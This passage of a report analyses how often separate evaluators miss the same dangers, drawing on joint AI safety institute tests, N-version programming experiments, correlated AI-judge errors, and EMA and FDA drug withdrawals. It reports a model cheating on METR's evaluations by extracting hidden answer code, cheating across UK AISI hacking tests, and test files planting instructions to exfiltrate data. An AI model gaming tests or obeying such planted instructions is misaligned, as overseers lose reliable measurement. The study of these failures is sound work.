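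The institutes' evaluations shared limitations that a comparison of their scores doesn't show. Both institutes had limited time with an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and both adapted their software to compensate. They warn that a version better suited to tools might perform better on many tests. If so, both would have underestimated o1's abilities for the same reason, even though they used different tasks.

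In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one set of results for both institutes. On a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Pooling may well make each result more reliable, but outsiders can't tell whether either institute alone would have reached a different conclusion, so the results give no evidence about whether the two tend to miss the same dangers.

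### The same model and the same questions

The cleanest comparison is from November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public question sets. They wanted to find out how much the testers' own choices affect the results. None of the questions concerned dangers.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports that on school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The three teams compared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its original error rate of 10.1% was more than two and a half times the corrected rate of 3.8%. If the test had measured a dangerous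 skill, the same errors would have led Singapore to underestimate that skill.

On a reading test, the same model scored 73.3% in the UK's evaluation, 77.5% in Singapore's and 82.7% in the US's. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its prompts. An evaluator who puts less effort into prompting can miss an ability the model has.

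The teams found the fault in the maths test only because their results differed. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on about 90% and probably not investigated further.

The institutes' international network aims to develop common methods, which remove accidental differences and make results easier to compare but also give evaluators the same blind spots. The network's third exercise, for example, used the American institute's version of one set of hacking tasks. If evaluators disagree less from year to year, they may have become more accurate or more alike.

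### When people and AI judges score the same run

According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), another of the network's exercises tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third exercise, in which nine members tested agents. Two models carried out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as fraud, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. People and two other AI models then each scored every run as a pass or a fail.

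Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human evaluators on 15% to 36% of the runs, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

These rates combine different kinds of disagreement. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The people recognised the request as malicious, but the AI judges missed the danger. In other runs, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The people counted this as a fail because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. Both had seen the same behaviour but disagreed about what counted as a fail. "Fail" could also mean that an agent had refused a harmless task or had been unable to use its tools, neither of which is much of a danger.

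The human scores weren't ground truth either. Seah and colleagues write that two annotators sometimes read the same run differently, one seeing harm where the other saw none. Some annotators were quicker than others to mark a run as impossible to score, and the disagreement rates leave out those runs. After feedback from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the AI verdicts off the main scoring sheet to reduce their influence on annotators, who could still look them up.

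Part of the exercise, run by the UK, the EU and Australia, shows how much disagreement chance alone can produce. Two models attempted 79 hacking tasks ten times each. One model solved 45 tasks (57%) in some attempts but not others, and the other did so for 39 (49%). If a model can do something dangerous in three attempts out of ten, an evaluator who tries once will miss it 70% of the time, and two such evaluators will both miss it 49% of the time. With ten attempts each, the chance of missing it falls to about 3% for a single evaluator and below 0.1% for both.

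Running more attempts doesn't help if both evaluators use the same settings and those settings hide the ability. One such setting may be the limit on how much computing an agent may use. In the joint exercise, doubling this limit made almost no difference to one model's results, even though that model often reached the limit. More recently, however, UK AISI reported that raising the limit changes the abilities it measures and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Evaluators that choose the same low limit to save money would therefore all underestimate a model.

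### One evaluator, three readings

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. For example, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

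| What METR does with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

All three figures come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 23 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If three evaluators had each used a different rule, they would have seemed to disagree seriously, even though none of them had overlooked anything.

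METR considers none of the three figures robust. The second range is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even under the usual rule, cheating that METR doesn't notice counts as success. The best rule depends on the danger being assessed. Cheating makes it harder to judge whether a model can do months of research by itself, but it is the behavior to measure when judging whether a model will break rules to reach a goal.

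Other evaluators will have to make the same choice. UK AISI wrote in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Like OpenAI, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold at which OpenAI's safety rules treat a model's ability to improve AI systems as critical. METR based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. The two conclusions are therefore not independent.

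METR also argued that the model's open misbehaviour was reassuring in one way, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This argument about detection rates is weaker than it looks. Open cheating is one of the easier dangers to find, and an evaluator who catches most of the easy ones may still miss most of the hard ones. The day after METR's post, OpenAI's staff received one of the warnings that came before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

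### What developers let outsiders publish

Most results from outside testers reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed its outside testers as METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and the two government institutes. OpenAI said that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

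Under such a policy, the developer decides which outside findings to publish. Dangers that a tester found and the developer missed are the most useful cases for estimating joint misses, but the developer has the least reason to discuss them in detail. A system card may also describe only the situation after the developer has seen the tester's results and fixed the problem, so a reader can't tell whether the developer had found the problem before seeing those results.

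METR published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol separately, but it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Outsiders can't check whether developers use such a right, so they can't be sure that the published verdicts are a fair sample.

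### Which disagreements are misses

These comparisons contain at least five kinds of disagreement, and only some of them show that an evaluator missed something.

| Cause | Example | Is it a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic couldn't use tests that need a model's private reasoning | Not on the strict definition, though the danger still gets through |
| Scope | The US and UK institutes gave o1 different tasks | Only if both looked for the danger |
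| Threshold or scoring rule | METR's three readings, or an agent that stops halfway | No, because both saw the behaviour |
| Faulty or weak method | Singapore's first maths score | Yes |
| Chance | A model that succeeds in some attempts and not in others | Yes, but more attempts reduce it |

Sorting the disagreements by cause changes the estimate. In the example of evaluators A and B, A flagged six dangers that B did not. If B had no access to the part of the model where two of them lay, and saw a third but thought it too minor to flag, then B overlooked only three. If one of the four dangers that only B flagged was outside A's scope, and A overlooked the rest, then A also overlooked three. Among the dangers that both could have found, both saw seven, including the one B thought too minor to flag. A alone saw three, and B alone saw three. The overlap formula then gives 10 × 10 / 7, or about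 14 real dangers, and the joint miss rate falls from 20% to 9%.

Both figures are valid. The 9% describes how well the two evaluators detect dangers that both have the access to find, still assuming that they are independent. It excludes the three dangers that only one of them could have found and any that neither could have found, which may be the ones that matter most. Analysts should report an access gap separately because giving the evaluator more access would fix it, whereas a second evaluator with the same access would miss the same dangers.

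To let others do this sorting, each evaluator would have to publish:

- the dangers it looked for, decided before testing, including those it didn't find
- what access it had, how many attempts it made and how much computing it allowed
- its threshold for flagging a danger and its scoring rule, with the results under other reasonable rules
- its verdict on each danger before it saw anyone else's, and any later change
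- the tests, software and results it had taken from the developer or from other evaluators

METR has already done part of the third item by publishing all three readings. The institutes in the 2024 exercise discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would help with the first item. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This would probably cover scope and access, but it doesn't specifically include the verdict an auditor reached before talking to the developer. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors before publication, so an auditor would have to save its first verdict before the company reviews the report.

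Evaluators have a good reason not to publish everything, since a developer could train a model on published test questions and make them useless. The UK institute kept most of its hacking tasks private. But evaluators could describe a danger by category, such as breaking into a company network, without releasing the task. If they agreed on the categories, an analyst could fill in three cells of the two-by-two table. To fill in the fourth, the dangers that neither evaluator flagged, the analyst would need models whose dangers are already known.

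## Experiments that measured shared errors in software and AI judges

Researchers who test computer programs or AI judges often know the right answers in advance, so they can give several programs or judges the same cases and count how often two or more, or all of them, are wrong together. The experiments in this section measured joint errors directly, though none involved oversight bodies.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

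In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming to make critical software more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, a computer would run all the versions at once, and the system would use the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

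Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different 200 for each so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared all 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

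Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

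The published counts also imply that when one program failed, any particular other program had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same case, compared with 0.05% if their failures had been independent. Dependence therefore made joint failures about 36 times as common, but the second program still correctly handled about 98% of the cases the first one got wrong.

Some pairs of programs did far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The programmers were on opposite sides of the country, so they are unlikely to have copied from each other.

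About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students allowed for an angle of zero between the points but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This caused one program to fail 231 times and a second program to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. But a shared fault doesn't always lead to joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more failed together only eight times. This is a good reason to be wary of estimating joint misses from a list of shared weaknesses, such as Dung and Mai's grid.

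### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow real diversity. They also claimed that a stricter experiment at UCLA had found hardly any shared faults.

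Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after the first results. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that the stricter experiment had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults instead of failures on the same inputs. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

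A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had meanwhile collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), whose authors include Knight and Kelly, appears to be the published version.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case, partly because they concluded only that independence failed for this particular program. They didn't say that using several versions is useless, and their own figures show that it helps. Taking the majority answer of three programs lowered the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, although independent failures would have lowered it to about one in a million.

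The critics' complaint about students has some force, but it applies equally to the UCLA experiments. Professionals might make fewer mistakes without making more varied ones. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet their program had failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none.

American aviation rules effectively allow the most critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a tester would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at such low failure rates, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

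### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a general formula for the effect in the first section's example of easy and hard dangers, where bodies that never communicate still miss the same ones. Take all the programmers who might have written a program, and let θ be the share of them whose programs would get a particular input wrong. θ is then a measure of how difficult that input is. If two programmers are picked at random, both will get that input wrong with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

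joint failure = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than that. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that both have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each comes up tails half the time, but they come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

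For oversight, suppose that each body misses 90% of dangers with a chance of 0.05, and the other 10% with a chance of 0.9.

- Each body's miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 13.5%.
- The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.3%. This is the sum of the squared mean, 1.8%, and the variance, 6.5%.
- The conditional miss probability is 8.3 / 13.5 = 62%.

Adding more bodies of the same kind helps much less than independence would suggest:

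| Number of bodies | Dangers that all of them miss | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.0000002% |

Hard dangers account for 97% of the dangers that both bodies miss. If both bodies halved their miss rate on the easy dangers, the joint miss rate would fall only from 8.3% to 8.2%. The conditional miss probability would rise to almost 73%, because the dangers they still missed would be mostly hard ones. A higher conditional miss probability therefore does not always mean worse oversight.

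The formula assumes that the same dangers are hard for both bodies. If their methods differ, the covariance between the two bodies' difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If each body had its own hard 10% of dangers, with no overlap, both would miss the same danger only 1.1% of the time, less often than if their misses were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they used invented distributions to show the size of the effect. In one of them, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote of five programs then lowers the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, it would lower the rate more than a hundred-thousandfold. They also point out that if most programmers get an input wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Oversight bodies can avoid this problem by acting on any single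 warning, but they will then act on more false alarms.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and 23 models running in five agent systems. The models were as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 screening tests. In the million-case test, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

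The joint failures came mostly from one mistake. Two of the conditions in the specification require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs all failed on the same inputs.

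Changing the agent system made little difference. Among pairs from different systems, 55% failed on identical inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The figure for pairs in different languages was also 55%.

Voting still helped, as it had with the students. Majority votes of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. But if two of the three programs come from the group of 16, voting doesn't help on the inputs where that group fails. An engineer might end up with such a trio after picking programs by three different companies' agents and thinking they were diverse.

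Like the original, this experiment covers a single small program, and each combination of model and language produced only one version. Still, it suggests that AI programmers' errors can be more alike than human programmers' errors, even when the AI-written programs are more reliable.

### Judges that are wrong together

Evaluators also use AI models to judge other models' behaviour, as Anthropic did in its exercise with OpenAI. A verdict looks more reliable when several judges agree. Three ways of measuring shared errors among AI models give figures that look similar but mean different things.

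Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different makers and architectures.

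This figure counts only the questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a conditional miss probability. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model is dangerous, two wrong answers are always the same, so the figure would be 100% however independent the models were. The result still matters for judging, because a judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

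Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what chance would produce. Their measure extends an older one:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the older version, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When the two models are equally accurate, this number equals the correlation coefficient r from the first section, so here the second model would also be wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong. The new measure also accounts for which wrong answer a model prefers and how strongly.

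Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When nine judges scored 39 models, every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. If this bias extends to judgements about safety, a Claude judge may be too lenient with Claude.

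The third approach measures the correlation between errors directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 between pairs of judges. The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. The paper converts the correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

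For nine judges, the effective number of votes is 2.18, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces the judges' noise, so it can't replace the joint miss rate, which was 5.1% for the nine judges.

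The first section's formula converts these correlations into the probability that one body misses a danger the other has missed. The last column below shows this probability for two bodies that each miss 20% of dangers.

| Pair | Error correlation | Conditional miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two student programs from 1986, chosen at random | 0.018 | 21% |
| AI judges based on different models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.24 | 39% |
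| AI judges that differ only in the random start of their training (same paper) | 0.36–0.39 | 49–51% |
| AI judges from different model families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 47% |
| AI judges from the same family (same paper) | 0.53 | 62% |
| Average pair among the nine judges | 0.39 | 51% |

The students' programs look almost independent here, but they were much more reliable than the judges, and their correlation may not hold at a miss rate of 20%. The AI judges' results are in the same range as the 42% for plugged screens at nuclear plants. The papers differ on how much changing the model family helps. It lowered the correlation considerably in *SynthAVE* and in one dataset of *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* concludes that changing the family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

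### Two kinds of judge

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with a different design are more likely to make different mistakes. The usual judge is a language model, which can reason and explain its verdict, whereas a "decision model" only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The paper compared each of two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison used 5,003 judgements that people had already made about essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts.

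The three language models also judged the items on which Jev made its 84 most confident errors in graded ratings. Of these 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong rating, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

The health advice result is the closest to a conditional miss probability, because those judgements were yes or no. When the Decider was confidently wrong, the language models were also wrong 44% of the time, compared with an expected 25%. This dependence is much weaker than the headline figure of 96% suggests.

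Panels of judges did no better than the best single judge. The researchers also simulated a system that keeps the decision model's confident verdicts and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. When that language model was one of the three cheaper ones, the system improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Jev's confident errors are also a selected subset of its errors. Across all of its errors, the language models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the dataset. The two kinds of judge may also have learned from the same sources, since the Decider's published training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model closely related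 to one of the three judges it was compared with.

### How much carries over to oversight bodies

The figures for AI judges apply most directly to evaluators that grade with AI models. If two institutes run different tests but use the same judge, that judge's mistakes affect both. Using judges from two companies probably reduces the overlap in errors, but the evidence suggests that a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 would remain.

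Even these figures could be too high or too low. Wrong labels in a dataset make them too high. If 5% of the labels were wrong, two perfect judges would both seem to err on those cases, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. But a dataset can contain only cases whose answers somebody knows. It leaves out the dangers nobody has thought of, which are presumably the hardest, so difficulty varies less in the dataset than in reality and the measured correlation is too low.

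The experiments are much weaker evidence about people in different organisations. Knight and Leveson's students all worked from the same specification, and the researchers tested every program on every input. An evaluator has to decide what to test for, with whatever access the developer allows, and may miss a danger because it never tested for it. The bodies' misses could overlap less than the students' did because the bodies differ in access and scope, or more if they use the same test sets.

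The students had no reason to hide a fault, whereas a developer might, and an evaluator that depends on that developer for work might not press it about the fault. The students also couldn't see one another's results, so the experiment didn't measure how one team's findings influence another's. The software experiments are good evidence that separate teams' misses tend to be positively correlated, but they don't show how strong the correlation would be between two human organisations.

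Mixing methods seems more promising than adding judges. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks, and cautions that unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation can itself be a warning sign. One method can catch what another misses, as when the request about stolen accounts in the institutes' joint exercise fooled the AI judges but not the people.

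Outsiders need to know which judges evaluators use to see how far they depend on the same ones. Anthropic disclosed that it used Claude in both its exercise with OpenAI and its search for break-ins. Seah and colleagues also published how often their AI judges disagreed with people. No common rule seems to require either kind of disclosure.

Even a published error rate isn't enough to estimate how often judges miss the same danger. As with developers' monitors, evaluators would have to run their judges on the same cases with known answers and publish which cases each judge got wrong.

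## Oversight failures in medicine, aviation and finance

Studies of student programmers and AI judges can show that separate reviewers make the same mistakes, but those reviewers aren't institutions. Drug regulators, aviation authorities and credit rating agencies are institutions, and in each of these fields more than one has checked the same product. None of them knew the right answer at the time, and it emerged only years later through side effects, crashes and defaults.

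### Two drug regulators and the same trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has reviewed new medicines since 1995, and the European Commission makes the final decision based on its advice. Both agencies rely mainly on trials run or paid for by the company that makes the drug.

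Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. They counted these first decisions:

| | EMA approved | EMA did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved | 90 | 1 |
| FDA did not approve | 8 | 8 |

The agencies agreed on 98 of the 107 applications, or 92%. Both approve most of what they review, and at these rates they would agree on about 79% of applications even if they decided independently. The similarity measure from the previous section, which subtracts chance agreement, gives (0.916 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.60.

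Agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted drugs or asked for a second look. According to Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, only two drugs still divided the agencies, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, and the EMA had approved both. (Brennan also writes that the FDA later approved all eight drugs it had first declined, but the totals work only if it approved six.)

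Kashoki and colleagues found that the agencies mostly disagreed about how well a drug worked, because they interpreted the same data differently or had received different data. Most of the FDA's later approvals relied on extra data that the EMA had already seen during its first review. Few of these disagreements were therefore about a danger that one agency found and the other missed. The agreements are even less informative, because the 90 drugs that both approved may include some with a danger that neither has noticed.

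The study, written by employees of the two agencies, attributes the high agreement to cooperation. The agencies share inspection reports and safety information, and they can jointly advise a company before it runs its trials. An EMA official quoted by Brennan says that both still evaluate applications "independently of each other". The agencies may well reach their verdicts separately, but they start from much the same evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on*, which covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved first through a fast route, found that 19 of the EMA's 28 later approvals used the same main trials as the FDA's but analysed them differently in some respect.

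RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in 2025 on a comparison of cell and gene therapy trials. In 13 of the 19 trials, the companies' results had different values at the two agencies, and in six the values differed by more than 10%. Comparing the two agencies' files could have revealed an error that neither agency could see in its own.

### Withdrawn drugs as ground truth

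A drug's dangers often appear only after many people have taken it, and regulators or companies may then withdraw it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers such withdrawals around the world between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 of the 462 products (9%) were withdrawn everywhere, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. The median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

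Not all of those 179 products show that other countries missed a danger. Some were probably never sold anywhere else. In other cases, regulators saw the same reports and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Onakpoya and colleagues didn't count how many drugs each country had approved, so their data can't give a miss rate. *How safe are new drugs?* does count approvals in Canada. Of the 528 new drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009, 22 (4.2%) later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

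To get a conditional miss probability, an analyst has to start from drugs that one regulator approved and later withdrew, and then look up what the other regulator did. McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014), in *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*, list the 19 drugs that left the market throughout the EU for safety reasons from 2002 to 2011. Six of these seem never to have had FDA approval, and the FDA probably never reviewed them. The other 13 did come before the FDA:

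| Drug and use | EU withdrawal and reason | What happened in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib, painkiller | 2004, blood clots | Approved, off the market in 2004 |
| Valdecoxib, painkiller | 2005, heart and skin disorders | Approved, off the market in 2005 |
| Sibutramine, obesity | 2010, heart disorders | Approved, off the market in 2010 |
| Dextropropoxyphene, painkiller | 2009, fatal overdoses | Approved, off the market in 2010 |
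| Rosiglitazone, diabetes | 2010, heart disorders | Approved, restricted in 2010, restrictions later lifted |
| Thioridazine, antipsychotic | 2005, heart disorders | Approved, generic versions stayed with a warning |
| Nefazodone, antidepressant | 2003, liver damage | Approved, generic version stayed with a warning |
| Carisoprodol, muscle relaxant | 2007, addiction and misuse | Approved, stayed on sale |
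| Orciprenaline, asthma | 2010, heart disorders | Approved, some forms stayed on sale |
| Rimonabant, obesity | 2008, psychiatric disorders | Not approved |
| Ximelagatran, anticoagulant | 2006, liver damage | Not approved |
| Lumiracoxib, painkiller | 2007, liver damage | Not approved |
| Sitaxentan, high blood pressure in the lungs | 2010, liver damage | Not approved |

The first four drugs are joint misses, since both sides approved them and both later removed them. The last four look like dangers that Europe missed and the FDA caught. In the five cases between them, the two sides still disagree about whether the drug is too dangerous to sell. The conditional miss probability for the FDA depends on what the analyst does with those five:

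| Coding | FDA also missed it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Every EU withdrawal shows a real miss | 9 of 13 (69%) | 39–91% |
| Leave out the five disputed drugs | 4 of 8 (50%) | 16–84% |
| The same, but count sitaxentan as an FDA miss | 5 of 8 (63%) | 24–91% |
| Every withdrawal, drugs first sold since 1994 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 21–86% |
| Leave out disputed drugs, first sold since 1994 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 10–82% |

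The third row is included because the FDA rejected sitaxentan mainly for lack of proof that it worked, so it may not have recognised the danger to the liver. The last two rows exclude drugs approved before the EMA existed, when national authorities applied looser rules. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat each drug as independent, but rofecoxib and valdecoxib belong to the same class and had similar problems.

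One regulator may refuse a drug that another approves even when both know of the same danger. According to McNaughton and colleagues, European regulators knew about rimonabant's psychiatric side effects and sitaxentan's liver toxicity when they approved the drugs, and judged the benefits to be greater. By the definitions used for AI evaluators, these were disagreements about the threshold. A strict analyst would exclude them, leaving even fewer cases.

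### The gaps in the drug record

The table covers only drugs that Europe allowed. Europe refused at least one drug from the same decade that the FDA approved and later removed. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) reports that tegaserod, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, left the US market in 2007 because of heart problems, and that the EU had refused it. A full search would probably find more.

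Just after that period, the FDA approved two diet drugs that the EMA rejected. In a BMJ column, Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked why the FDA had approved them. One of the drugs, lorcaserin, left the US market in 2020 after a large trial pointed to a cancer risk. The other is still on sale.

The data omit drugs that both regulators refused because of a danger. AI evaluators' lists have the opposite gap, because they omit the dangers that both evaluators missed. Some of the drugs that both regulators wrongly approved are identified over time, but a drug that both refused never reaches enough patients to show whether they were right.

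The conditional miss probability doesn't need that missing cell, but the correlation coefficient does. Take the four joint misses, the four drugs that only Europe let through and the one that only the FDA did:

| Dangerous drugs both turned away | FDA's overall miss rate | Its miss rate when Europe missed | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 30 | 13% | 50% | 0.56 |
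| 100 | 5% | 50% | 0.61 |

Kashoki and colleagues' table includes eight applications in three years that neither agency approved at first, so both could plausibly turn away ten or more dangerous drugs in a decade. But the agencies' reasons were mostly about effectiveness, so someone would have to read the refusals to count those that concerned a danger.

Withdrawal is also imperfect ground truth for whether a drug is dangerous. Bindel and Seifert describe how the maker of doxylamine, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects. Researchers later disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013. Tegaserod returned in 2019, for women only. EU regulators also disagree with each other. Four member states withdrew the painkiller nimesulide, but McNaughton and colleagues found it still on sale in 15 others after the EMA had reviewed the evidence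 and backed the drug.

Bindel and Seifert's larger list shows how hard the matching is. They count 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026. The EMA withdrew nine of these, and 25 are still on sale in at least one EU country. They could not find 130 in any European database, possibly because Europe never approved them or because a national authority dropped them long ago. The list also names rimonabant and sitaxentan as US removals, although the FDA approved neither, so anyone using it to count joint misses should check each entry against the approval records.

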